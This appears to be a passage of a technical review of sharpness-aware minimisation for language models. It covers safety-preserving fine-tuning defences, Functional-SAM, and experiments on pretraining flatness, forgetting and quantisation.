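| Llama 3.1-8B, StrongReject | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
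| Llama 3.1-8B, SimpleQA | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

The recovery on IFEval is substantial, although it came with some loss of safety on Llama. The paper's headline figure, an average of percentage changes over ten tests, is less informative. OGPSA raises it from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen, but about 7.5 of those 8.8 points come from SimpleQA, where the starting score is so low that small changes become large percentages. In an SFT test, OGPSA increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while mixing in general data took over four hours.

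Bach and colleagues protect safety by choosing which examples to use in later fine-tuning. For each batch, they discard examples with an unusually high or low loss, compute each remaining example's gradient length, and train on the 20% of the batch whose gradient lengths are closest to the median. The figures below are the percentages of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the four stages of fine-tuning.

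| Fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA (adapters in separate directions) | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Selection by gradient length | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Random selection helps a little, so some of the benefit comes from training on less data. The rest depends on which examples remain. Average task scores with gradient selection were about equal to or higher than those with all the examples. The method needed no safety data, but it required 51% more computation.

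Many of the examples with large gradients had very short answers, whereas the models normally gave long ones. Some of the lost safety may therefore come from a forced change in style, as in the cases of spurious forgetting. Bach and colleagues also tried limiting the size of each gradient, which barely helped. This is a weak test of whether smaller updates would work as well, because AdamW largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size. Lowering the learning rate would be a better test.

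Selecting fine-tuning examples with smaller gradients also preserved more of the flat region that the original safety training had produced. Bach and colleagues moved the fine-tuned weights in random directions and measured how safe the model remained. On this measure, Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.5 before fine-tuning, 65.5 after training on the selected examples and 48.8 after training on those with the largest gradients.

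### Resistance to wanted changes

A model that resists harmful fine-tuning might also resist useful fine-tuning. Raising Vaccine's radius from 0.01 to 10 reduced harmful answers from 54.4% to 44.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on the new sentiment task from 94.4% to 89.0%. Adding a very strong EWC penalty during the later fine-tuning cut accuracy to 54.4%. Booster did not lower accuracy on the sentiment task, averaging 93.0% compared with 90.4% after ordinary safety training.

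These figures concern an unrelated task. A developer may instead want to correct the safety training itself, for example because the model refuses harmless medical questions. Selecting examples by gradient length could hinder this, because examples that contradict the model's current behaviour tend to have large gradients, and the filter would discard many of them.

The closest evidence on unlearning is the retraining experiment by Fan and colleagues. SAM slowed the return of removed knowledge, but heavier retraining still recovered much of it in every version they tested. SAM would also slow a developer who had removed too much and wanted to restore some of it. But the developer, unlike someone with only the released model, can go back to a copy of the weights saved before unlearning.

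## Pretraining with SAM: why the loss got worse

The Taylor argument is a reason to use SAM while a model first learns what it should later keep. For most of a language model's knowledge, that means pretraining, where doubling the work per step adds a large amount of computation. SAM usually improves image classifiers, but it has done little to lower the loss of language models and has sometimes raised it.

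In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on C4, a large collection of cleaned web text. At 23.9 million parameters, the evaluation loss was 3.57 with AdamW and 3.59 with SAM, which means the SAM model gave the correct tokens about 2% less probability on average. This is a small loss of quality, but each SAM step took twice as much compute. At 1.2 billion parameters, training with SAM failed numerically until the team started with a small radius and raised it gradually.

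Later experiments on small models also found little benefit. Geetika and colleagues continued pretraining two released models on just under 400 million tokens of educational web pages. In *Temperon*, Mastromichalakis (2026) pretrained a model of GPT-2's size on Wikipedia articles. The table converts all results to loss, so a positive difference means SAM did worse.

| Model and base optimiser | Loss without SAM | Loss with SAM | Difference |
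|---|---|---|---|
| 23.9 million parameters, AdamW, C4 | 3.57 | 3.59 | +0.02 |
| GPT-2 small, AdamW, continued | 3.141 | 3.141 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-70M, AdamW, continued | 3.527 | 3.520 | −0.007 |
| GPT-2 small, Muon, continued | 3.134 | 3.139 | +0.006 |
| Pythia-70M, Muon, continued | 3.515 | 3.516 | +0.001 |
| GPT-2 size, Muon, from scratch | 3.318 | 3.310 | −0.008 |
| GPT-2 size, Muon, 20 passes over a small sample | 5.014 | 5.196 | +0.182 |

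Most of these differences are tiny. Mastromichalakis's gain of 0.008 comes from one run with each method and took 73% more time. Using that extra time for ordinary training would probably have produced a larger improvement. Switching SAM on only for the last 30% of the steps gave a loss of 3.305 and took 23% more time than plain Muon.

The last row is more surprising, because SAM is usually promoted as improving performance on new data when a model can overfit its training set. Twenty passes over 20 million tokens should allow overfitting, yet SAM did much worse. This was also a single run with each method, but the gap is far larger than the noise Mastromichalakis measured in the main experiment.

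### Two parts of the penalty

Singh and colleagues looked for the cause in SAM's penalty on the length of the gradient. The gradient of this penalty is Hg/|g|, which they split into two parts that depend on how the network's outputs change with its weights.

A language model first computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Let z be the list of logits, p the probabilities, and y a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. The prediction error is e = p − y. If J is the matrix of slopes of the logits with respect to the weights, the chain rule gives

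g = Jᵀe

A small change to the weights alters this gradient in two ways, because it changes both the errors e and the slopes J. The Hessian therefore has two terms:

H = JᵀSJ + Σ eₖ∇²zₖ

where S is the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. The first term, called the Gauss–Newton term, is the curvature the loss would have if the logits were linear in the weights. The second contains the second derivatives of the logits themselves. Multiplying each term by g/|g| splits the gradient of SAM's penalty:

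logit part: JᵀSJg/|g|

functional part: Σ eₖ(∇²zₖ)g/|g|

A small example shows how the error and the slope of the logit can work against each other. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens using a single logit z = vw, where v and w are its weights. The correct token has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the size of the error is 1 − p. At v = w = 1, p is 0.731 and the error is 0.269. SAM with a radius of 0.1 moves both weights down to 0.929, where p is 0.703 and the error is 0.297. The push on each weight is the error multiplied by the slope of the logit with respect to that weight, and every push here raises its weight.

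| Where the quantities come from | Error | Slope | Push on each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the original point (ordinary training) | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 |
| Both from the uphill point (SAM) | 0.297 | 0.929 | 0.276 |
| Only the error from the uphill point | 0.297 | 1 | 0.297 |
| Only the slope from the uphill point | 0.269 | 0.929 | 0.250 |

The larger error makes the model become confident faster, while the smaller slope slows the growth of the weights. SAM combines the two effects, and in this case the first is slightly larger. It grows relative to the second as the weights grow, since the ratio of the logit part to the functional part in this model is 2zp when the weights are equal, which gives 1.5 at z = 1 and 5.7 at z = 3.

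Singh and colleagues measured the two parts in real networks and found that the logit part dominated in language models. They give this as the reason SAM works less well for language than for vision.

### Flatness from overconfidence

The matrix S depends on the model's probabilities but not on the correct answer. With two possible tokens, the curvature of the loss with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which shrinks as the model becomes more certain of either token.

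| Probability of token A | p(1 − p) | Loss if A comes next | Loss if B comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

A model that gives A a probability of 0.99 has about a twenty-fifth of the curvature of an undecided one, even when B is correct and the loss is 4.61. An optimiser that lowers the logit part can therefore flatten the loss by making the model overconfident, without improving what it has learned. Singh and colleagues call this spurious sharpness minimisation.

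This kind of flatness raises the loss on text because the next token is often uncertain even for a perfect model. Suppose token A follows a certain phrase 80% of the time and token B follows it 20% of the time, and the model's only weight is the logit for A over B. Ordinary training with small steps settles at a probability of 0.80 for A, which gives the lowest possible average loss. SAM with a radius of 0.5, using one example at a time, settles at about 0.85.

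| | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Curvature | 0.160 | 0.128 |
| Average loss | 0.500 | 0.509 |

SAM overshoots here because moving to the uphill point increases the model's errors, and increases them more on the common examples. At p = 0.80, the error rises from 0.20 to 0.29 on an example of A and from 0.80 to 0.87 on an example of B. A is also four times as common, so the extra push towards A outweighs the extra push towards B. If A always came next, as when a picture has one undisputed label, extra confidence would not raise the loss.

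*Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) argues that SAM prevents overconfident predictions. Its proof uses the fact that SAM computes each update from the gradient at a point a distance ρ uphill from the current weights. If the loss does not curve downwards too strongly along the way, it is at least ρ|g|/2 higher at that point, where g is the gradient at the current weights. The typical (geometric mean) probability of a correct answer is then at most e^(−ρ|g|/2) times its value at the current weights. If ρ|g| is 0.1, for example, the probability is at least about 5% lower. SAM therefore trains from a point where the model is less sure of the correct answers.

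But this does not determine how confident the model will be after training. In the example with A and B, the model also assigns a lower probability to whichever token is correct at the uphill point, and it still ends up overconfident. The two accounts could both be right about different networks. In the vw example, the functional part keeps the weights small, which limits the size of the logits, so a network where that part dominates might well become less confident under SAM.

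Dividing all the logits by one number is a simple way to check how much of a worse loss comes from overconfidence. In the A and B example, dividing the SAM model's logit by 1.25 brings the probability back to 0.80 and removes all the extra loss. If a well-chosen divisor closed the gap between a real SAM model and an AdamW model, overconfidence would be a good explanation of the gap.

### Functional-SAM

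Singh and colleagues' remedy is to keep the functional part and drop the logit part. One step of their method, Functional-SAM, runs as follows.

1. Compute the logits, the errors e and the gradient g at the current weights θ.
2. Move the weights uphill to θ + ε, as in SAM.
3. Compute the slopes J at the uphill point, but multiply them by the errors from the original point.
4. Return to θ and pass the result to AdamW in place of the ordinary gradient.

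The resulting gradient is

g_F = J(θ + ε)ᵀe(θ)

whereas SAM would use J(θ + ε)ᵀe(θ + ε). This is the last row of the vw table, with a push of 0.250. In the A and B example, where the logit is the weight, the slope is 1 everywhere. Functional-SAM is then the same as ordinary training and settles at the correct probability of 0.80. The program never has to build the matrix J, because an ordinary backward pass from the uphill point gives the product directly if it starts from the stored errors. A step therefore costs about as much as a SAM step.

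Earlier work on images had already suggested that SAM's benefit comes mostly from its change to the slopes. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, studied training on images with wrong labels, where Foret and colleagues had seen their largest gains. In deep networks, changing only the slopes recovered most of SAM's benefit. Changing only the errors did not reproduce it, although this had seemed a natural explanation because it gives relatively more weight to low-loss examples, which tend to be correctly labelled. A simpler penalty that imitates the slope change on the last layer's weights and inputs also recovered a large share of the benefit.

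The second remedy, preconditioned SAM, scales the perturbation much as AdamW scales its steps, so the uphill direction follows g/√v instead of g. If two weights have their typical gradients of 1 and 0.1, ordinary SAM moves the first ten times as far as the second, while preconditioned SAM moves both equally.

This scaling should weaken the logit part, because weights with large squared gradients also tend to have high Gauss–Newton curvature (EWC uses the same relation to estimate a weight's importance). Spreading the perturbation over other weights puts less of it in the directions where overconfidence can lower the penalty most. But the scaling only shrinks the logit part, whereas Functional-SAM removes it from the update.

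Both methods reached a lower loss than AdamW and SAM after the same number of steps, and combining the two methods improved the results further. Singh and colleagues found this in runs of a fixed length and in runs that grew longer with model size, up to more than a billion parameters. This is good evidence for their diagnosis, since SAM did slightly worse than AdamW until they removed the suspected cause, and then did better. It is weaker evidence that a developer should use the methods, because AdamW could take about twice as many steps with the same computation.

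SAM measures its gradient at a point uphill from the current weights, so it need not settle where the ordinary loss is lowest. This displacement alone can't explain SAM's worse loss, because Functional-SAM also measures its gradient at the uphill point and still beat AdamW. Geetika and colleagues proved a convergence bound for SAM with Muon that reflects the displacement through an error term, which grows with the radius and remains however long training lasts. The bound is an upper limit, so the actual error could be much smaller.

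### A lower eigenvalue and a worse model

SAM did reduce sharpness. In Singh and colleagues' measurements, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was 10.61 with AdamW and 2.71 with SAM, the lowest of the methods they compared. Functional-SAM reached a better loss than SAM at a sharper point, and choosing the least sharp of these models would have meant choosing the one with the worst loss.

Overconfidence probably isn't the whole reason for the fourfold drop in curvature. In the A and B example, cutting the curvature to a quarter would require a probability of about 0.96 and would raise the loss by 0.17, far more than the 0.02 increase from SAM on C4. Perhaps SAM also reduced the slopes J, or raised confidence mainly on the tokens that contribute most to the largest eigenvalue, where the extra confidence may have raised the loss only slightly.

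Curvature can also rise with confidence, because a network usually makes its logits larger by increasing its weights, which can make the slopes larger too. In the vw model with equal weights, the Gauss–Newton term's largest eigenvalue is 2zp(1 − p). It rises from 0.39 at z = 1 to 0.42 at z = 2, then falls to 0.07 at z = 5. The trace and directional sharpness also depend on confidence, because both contain the same Gauss–Newton term. An experimenter who reports lower sharpness after SAM should therefore also report how confident the model has become.

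Moving the weights tests flatness more directly. After their continued pretraining, Geetika and colleagues rounded each model's main weight matrices to four bits per weight, a common way to save memory, and measured the rise in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. On Pythia-70M, rounding raised perplexity by 11.1% after AdamW and 10.5% after AdamW with SAM. On GPT-2 small, the rises were 3.55% and 3.58%. SAM gave at most a little protection against rounding. The result may not apply to fine-tuning, which moves the weights in different directions, and these runs used SAM for only a short time.

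### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning moves the weights much less than pretraining does, which could help or hurt SAM. Overconfidence has less time to build up in a short run, and many fine-tuning tasks have only one correct answer, so extra confidence does little harm. But over a very short distance the logits change almost linearly with the weights, so their second derivatives matter little and nearly all of SAM's effect comes from the logit part.

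Luo and colleagues' work on preference training is the closest later test, and it favours the half of SAM that Singh and colleagues discard. Logits-SAM perturbs only the output layer. In the classifier they used for their theory, the features are fixed and the logits are exactly linear in the trained weights, so the functional part is zero and the whole of SAM's benefit comes from the logit part. (In a full model, perturbing the output layer also changes the slopes for earlier layers, so the separation is less clean.)

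Logits-SAM also improved results with methods related to DPO. With CPO, it raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.0 to 13.3. With SLiC-HF, it raised Pythia-2.8B's win rate on dialogue from 65.3 to 71.9. Preference training works largely by making a model more confident in some answers and less confident in others, so changes to the logits may be useful there even if they are unhelpful in pretraining.

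On Mistral-7B, the Hessian's trace fell by 11%, but the trace with respect to the logits fell by only 5%. A uniform change of that size would explain only about half of the 11% drop, which also suggests that more than confidence changed. Luo and colleagues did not run Functional-SAM, and ordinary SAM on Pythia-2.8B ran out of memory on their hardware, so it is unclear whether either would have done better.

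Mastromichalakis tested ordinary SAM by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on four GLUE tasks with a radius of 0.05. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Task | No SAM | SAM throughout | SAM in the last 30% of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 78.19 | 75.96 | 78.70 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 90.97 | 90.26 | 91.58 |
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 90.90 | 90.45 | 90.89 |
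| CoLA (grammar) | 62.04 | 61.33 | 62.48 |
| Average | 80.52 | 79.50 | 80.91 |

Using SAM throughout training lowered every score. Radii of 0.02 and 0.01 prevented this drop but never improved a score. This conflicts with the improvements that Bahri and colleagues found on T5 and Cheng and colleagues found on RoBERTa. Mastromichalakis did not measure confidence or separate the two parts of the penalty, so we can't tell whether SAM failed here for the same reason as on C4.

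None of these fine-tuning trials compares SAM with Functional-SAM or measures whether removing the logit part changes how much a model forgets. That comparison matters because the two kinds of flatness may not last equally well through later training. Flatness that comes from confidence can disappear once the weights move far enough, as in the earlier example of a model whose log-odds fell from 10 to −2. A network whose logits respond less to changes in its weights should be less likely to undergo such a large drop.

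Watts and colleagues found that models pretrained with SAM forgot less even when their base loss was similar or worse, so a slightly worse loss before fine-tuning is not necessarily a reason to reject SAM.

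## Pretraining experiments: flattening the base model before fine-tuning

Watts and colleagues tested the Taylor argument directly by pretraining models with SAM, fine-tuning them in the ordinary way, and measuring what they had forgotten. They also tried a higher peak learning rate and a shorter annealing phase, which both reduce sharpness without extra computation.

### The models and the fine-tuning runs

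They pretrained small versions of the open model OLMo on web text, using either AdamW or SAM with a radius of 0.05.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 4 to 64 billion | 200 to 3,200 |
| 60 million | 12 to 192 billion | 200 to 3,200 |
| 150 million | 15 to 120 billion | 100 to 800 |

The experiments consisted of more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. The five fine-tuning datasets were StarCoder (program code), GSM8K and StackMathQA (mathematics), Tülu-3 (instructions) and MusicPile (text about music). Fine-tuning always used AdamW and at most 10 million tokens, with dozens of learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.01. Forgetting was measured as the rise in loss on held-out web text.

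Each pretraining learning rate was chosen to give AdamW the lowest base loss, then reused for SAM. This favours AdamW when comparing base models, but not necessarily when comparing forgetting, because the learning rate that gave the lowest base loss was not the one that gave the least forgetting.

### Comparing frontiers instead of single runs

Suppose two base models, A and B, each go through fine-tuning at two learning rates, with these invented results:

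| Fine-tuning rate | A: loss on new task | A: loss on old data | B: loss on new task | B: loss on old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.80 | 3.50 | 2.70 | 3.55 |
| High | 2.70 | 3.80 | 2.62 | 4.00 |

At either rate, A seems to forget less. But A needs the high rate to reach a loss of 2.70 on the new task, which leaves its loss on old data at 3.80. B reaches 2.70 at the low rate, with a loss of 3.55 on old data. B is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants a loss of 2.70 on the new task, although comparing the models at one shared rate would favour A.

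The learning–forgetting frontier avoids this mistake by keeping only the runs that no other run beats on both old-data loss and new-task loss. Base models are then compared by their loss on old data at the same loss on the new task. The frontier uses the final loss on old data, not just the rise, so a base model that starts out worse doesn't look better because its loss rises less.

The search over learning rates is essential because, as Rofin and colleagues found, the rate affects forgetting even at equal fine-tuning loss. A frontier still covers only the settings that were tried. The main frontiers in this study do not include replay or LoRA, either of which might narrow the gap between two base models.

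### SAM throughout pretraining

Pretraining with SAM gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than AdamW across the three model sizes and five datasets. The largest improvement that Watts and colleagues quote is for the 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on StarCoder. At equal fine-tuning loss, the loss on web text rose by 0.5 for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model, which is 80% less forgetting. The typical probability of the correct token therefore fell by 39% with AdamW and 10% with SAM. In an earlier version of the study, the SAM models fine-tuned on StarCoder also reached a lower loss on the new code, so their reduced forgetting did not come from learning less.

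The benefit was large on StarCoder and MusicPile, and smallest on Tülu-3. This may be because instructions resemble web text more than code does, and fine-tuning on familiar material should do less damage for SAM to prevent.

SAM's advantage on StarCoder also grew as the 60-million-parameter model's pretraining increased from 12 to 192 billion tokens. The AdamW models became more fragile with longer pretraining, as in the overtraining experiments by Springer and colleagues, while SAM slowed this change. But the tuned learning rate fell from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion, and a lower peak rate makes forgetting worse by itself, so some of the growing gap may come from the falling rate. The comparison at any one number of tokens is sound, since both optimisers used the same rate.

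A SAM model might also forget less because SAM trains more slowly, leaving the model at an earlier and less fragile stage. To test this, the team compared 60-million-parameter checkpoints with equal base loss. They set a fine-tuning loss that every checkpoint could reach and, for each checkpoint, used the run that reached it with the least forgetting. The SAM models still forgot less. On StarCoder, MusicPile and StackMathQA, the AdamW models retained less after fine-tuning once their base loss had fallen to about 3.43, while the SAM models kept improving over the same range. Slower training therefore can't be the main explanation.

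SAM's extra computation is harder to dismiss. A SAM run on 96 billion tokens takes about as much computation as an AdamW run on 192 billion. Training AdamW on the extra tokens would probably not close the gap on StarCoder, because longer pretraining made the AdamW models more fragile. Using the same computation to train a larger AdamW model might, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

SAM can also be combined with a remedy applied during fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues added EWC's penalty while fine-tuning the 60-million-parameter models on StarCoder and MusicPile. They tuned the penalty's strength separately for the two base models and arrived at the same value. The SAM model still had the better frontier with the penalty.

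### Higher learning rates and shorter annealing

The team next kept AdamW and changed only the pretraining schedule of the 60-million-parameter model, trained on 192 billion tokens. They tried five peak learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.003. The base loss was lowest at 0.0003, but the frontier on StarCoder kept improving as the rate rose, so a rate ten times higher gave a better starting point for fine-tuning despite its higher base loss.

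Shorter annealing had a similar effect. These runs held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up and lowered it to a tenth of its peak at the end. Annealing over the last 20% of training gave the best base loss, but the shortest phase tested, 5%, gave the best frontier.

The runs in these experiments differed only in their learning-rate schedule, so they provide some of the causal evidence that Rofin and colleagues could not get from public checkpoints. They still don't isolate sharpness, because the learning rate also affects what a model learns.

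Results from Yano and colleagues suggest that annealing also affects larger models, and that even a late decay can matter. When they kept the learning rate constant throughout pretraining but lowered it to zero during mid-training, the average score after SFT was lower than with no decay, by 0.8 points at 1 billion parameters and 2.5 points at 8 billion.

Neither change to the schedule adds compute, so SAM has to outperform both. The main comparisons between SAM and AdamW use learning rates chosen for base loss, which are not AdamW's best rates for preventing forgetting. A stronger test would choose the learning rate and annealing length for each optimiser by its frontier, then measure how much SAM still adds.

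### Rounding and random noise

The base model influences how fine-tuning moves the weights, which complicates using fine-tuning as a test of flatness. Watts and colleagues therefore also changed the weights in two ways that involve no training.

The first was 4-bit quantisation, which rounds the weights and so moves nearly all of them slightly. In the 60-million-parameter models, SAM reduced the resulting rise in loss at every pretraining length from 12 to 192 billion tokens. At 24 billion, loss rose by 0.08 with SAM and 0.14 with AdamW. Rounding did more damage to models pretrained for longer, and for those SAM cut the rise to between a third and a half of AdamW's. Higher peak learning rates and shorter annealing also reduced the damage.

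These gains are much larger than the ones Geetika and colleagues found when they quantised GPT-2 and Pythia. Their SAM runs may have been too short to flatten the loss, or those models may not have been fragile enough to benefit.

The second change was random noise. For a layer with weight matrix W, the test used

W + γ|W| × Z/|Z|

where Z is a matrix of random numbers and γ ranges from 0.009 to 0.025. The noise was thus 0.9% to 2.5% as long as the layer's own weights. Scaling it this way avoids the main objection by Dinh and colleagues to measures of sharpness, since enlarging one layer and shrinking the next enlarges and shrinks the noise along with them. SAM models lost less here as well, with the biggest advantage after the longest pretraining.

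The noise test is good evidence that SAM makes the loss flatter on average around the base model, because the noise has a fixed size and a random direction. Quantisation is slightly weaker evidence, because the rounding error depends on how the weights are distributed, so SAM could help just by producing fewer unusually large weights.

### Using SAM only during annealing

Pretraining may not need SAM throughout. Since fragility increases when the learning rate falls, Watts and colleagues tried using AdamW for the first 90% of training and SAM only for the annealing phase. This adds about 10% to the computation, compared with 100% when SAM is used throughout.

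For a 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens, late SAM gave a better frontier on StarCoder than annealing with AdamW, and it kept much of the benefit of using SAM throughout. It also reduced the damage from 4-bit rounding. This agrees with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's image experiments, in which SAM helped when applied late in training but not when applied early.

The AdamW baseline annealed over the last 10% of training. AdamW had done better on the frontier when it annealed over the last 5%, so shortening the baseline's anneal might provide some of late SAM's advantage without extra compute.

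### The test on OLMo-2-1B

The largest experiment started from a released checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B that had been trained on 4 trillion tokens. The team mid-trained it on 50 billion more, once with AdamW and once with SAM. Both runs followed the original mid-training recipe, except that they used a shorter context length and a larger batch to compensate. The SAM phase covers just over 1% of all pretraining tokens, so it adds roughly 1% to the total computation.

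Before fine-tuning, the model pretrained with AdamW averaged 43.2 on ten benchmarks of knowledge, reading and reasoning, and the model pretrained with SAM averaged 42.9. The team fine-tuned both on four datasets at 20 learning rates and compared them at equal fine-tuning loss. They measured each model's forgetting as the drop in its benchmark average from 43.2, so the SAM model's figure includes the 0.3 points by which it started lower.

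| Fine-tuning dataset | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
|---|---|
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
| MusicPile (music) | No figure given |

The paper is inconsistent about MusicPile. In the results, Watts and colleagues write that the SAM model was more robust across all four datasets, but in the conclusion they write that SAM did not reduce forgetting on MusicPile. The appendix plots a frontier for each dataset but has no table of scores that could settle the question. The conclusion is probably right, because there they make a more specific claim and admit a failure. Their project page is consistent with this, since they mention only MetaMath, Tülu-3 and quantisation in the main result.

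This failure on MusicPile reverses the pattern in the small models, where MusicPile was one of the two datasets on which SAM helped most and Tülu-3 was the one on which it helped least. At a billion parameters, Tülu-3 gave the best result. The small experiments therefore don't predict well which kinds of fine-tuning will benefit in a larger model. Part of the reversal could be due to the different measures of forgetting, which were loss on web text in the small models and benchmark scores here.

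The MetaMath figure is also hard to interpret because one of the ten benchmarks is GSM8K, the source of many MetaMath problems. Fine-tuning on MetaMath should raise the GSM8K score while other scores fall, so the average mixes what the model learned with what it forgot. The average over the other nine benchmarks would be a better measure of forgetting.

GSM8K also accounts for most of the quantisation result. After 4-bit rounding, the SAM model's average score fell 40% less than the AdamW model's, again measured from a baseline of 43.2.

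| Tests | AdamW | AdamW after rounding | SAM | SAM after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 43.2 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 40.6 |
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| Average of the other nine | 43.1 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 41.2 |

Rounding halved the AdamW model's GSM8K score, and this one test accounts for about 80% of the difference between the two rounded models. Without GSM8K, SAM reduces the damage by about 17%, rather than 40%. The GSM8K difference is too large to ignore, and may arise because a maths solution needs many correct steps in a row, so small errors add up. But the 40% figure reflects a big improvement on that test and small ones on most of the others.

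### How well the curvature formula predicts forgetting

Watts and colleagues also tested whether the quadratic formula, ½ΔᵀHΔ, describes the damage from a real fine-tuning run, and whether SAM reduces curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights. These are the two assumptions that link SAM to forgetting. Both tests used the 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on StarCoder.

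The first test used the actual displacement from each run to compute the formula's prediction, then compared it with the observed loss. The formula was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates and usually overestimated the damage at higher ones. It was less accurate after longer pretraining, and less accurate for AdamW models than for SAM models.

A loss that curves near its minimum but straightens out further away behaves this way. One example is L = √(1 + ax²) − 1, which has curvature a at x = 0.

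| Curvature a | Displacement x | Predicted rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.118 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 4.10 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.87 |

The prediction is close for the short move. For the long move, it is three times too high in the sharp model and 1.4 times too high in the flat one, so reducing the curvature tenfold cuts the damage by a factor of 4.7 rather than 10.

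The team treats the formula as a rough upper limit on forgetting and argues that SAM lowers this limit. This is reasonable, but lowering an upper limit does not guarantee less forgetting. The limit was also loosest for AdamW models with long pretraining, where SAM had its largest advantage. The formula is therefore better at explaining why SAM helps than how much it helps.

In the second test, directional sharpness rose for both optimisers as pretraining got longer, but it rose more slowly with SAM and was lower at every length. Higher peak learning rates also lowered it. The small-network and instruction-tuning studies did not include this measurement.

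From this result, the team infers that SAM helps by flattening the loss along the fine-tuning direction, not by shortening the displacement. The claim about flattening is well supported, but ruling out a shorter displacement requires the displacement lengths, which they do not report. The lengths may well be close, since AdamW tends to take steps of similar size on different models when the learning rate is the same. They also measured sharpness at only one fine-tuning learning rate, 0.0004, whereas they made their main comparisons of forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss.

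### Confidence and margins as other explanations

Lower curvature could partly reflect overconfidence, a problem Singh and colleagues identified in language models trained with SAM. The pretraining study doesn't test for this, but other researchers could use the released models to do so, such as the 20-million-parameter SAM checkpoint that Watts published as *OLMo 20m 64B sam cosine*.

*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, gives more reason to look at the logits. It compared AdamW with Muon on models of 30 to 600 million parameters, using nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Muon always gave the lower pretraining loss. For a 60-million-parameter model fine-tuned on StackMathQA, Muon gave the better frontier at 2.4 billion pretraining tokens, but AdamW gave the better one at the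 larger amounts of data. The reversal also appeared when the team chose the pretraining settings by the frontier. That comparison is fairer, and it has not yet been made for SAM.

They explain the reversal by how clearly the correct token stands out from the others. For each prediction, they take the correct token's logit minus the average of the wrong ones, and divide by the standard deviation of the wrong ones. If the correct logit is 10 and the wrong ones average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio r is 4. Suppose fine-tuning acts like random noise on the logits, with the same standard deviation as the wrong logits. The expected share of wrong tokens that stay below the correct one is then at least

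r² / (r² + 3)

which is 84% when r is 4 and 92% when r is 6. In the language models, this ratio was higher for Muon with little pretraining data and higher for AdamW with a lot, matching the change in the frontiers. The team also proved a related result for a simple linear memory after one training step, with plain gradient descent standing in for AdamW.

This explanation is compatible with the one based on curvature, and it has its own weakness, since fine-tuning does not change logits at random. But it shows that two optimisers can differ in forgetting for reasons that a Hessian measurement might not detect. Measuring the same ratio in SAM models would show whether SAM raises it.

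### Scale, cost and other kinds of fine-tuning

The controlled experiments stop at 150 million parameters, and the one larger test used a model with about a billion. At 800 tokens per parameter, SAM's advantage was greater at 60 and 150 million parameters than at 20 million, but three small sizes are too few to establish a trend. Many of the largest gains came at 3,200 tokens per parameter. By comparison, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was trained on nearly 4 trillion tokens, or fewer than 600 per parameter, so a larger model may be less fragile to begin with.

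Li and colleagues' results suggest that differences between optimisers could appear earlier in larger models. On StackMathQA, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter in the smallest model and at 10 in the largest. Whether SAM's advantage over AdamW follows the same pattern is unknown.

If SAM works when used only in mid-training, its extra computation is no longer a strong objection. The remaining drawback is that the base model may be slightly worse, which matters most to developers who expect little later training. Developers who plan many rounds of fine-tuning have more to gain, but every experiment here measured forgetting after a single round. Ordinary fine-tuning in the first round might remove some of the flatness that SAM produced before the second round begins.

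These experiments also used only supervised fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues leave RL, preference training and adapters such as LoRA to future work. The lack of RL experiments is important because RL is now a major part of post-training and can cause much less forgetting than SFT, as it did in the mathematics experiments by Huan and colleagues. If RL does little damage to an ordinary base model, there is less forgetting for SAM to prevent.
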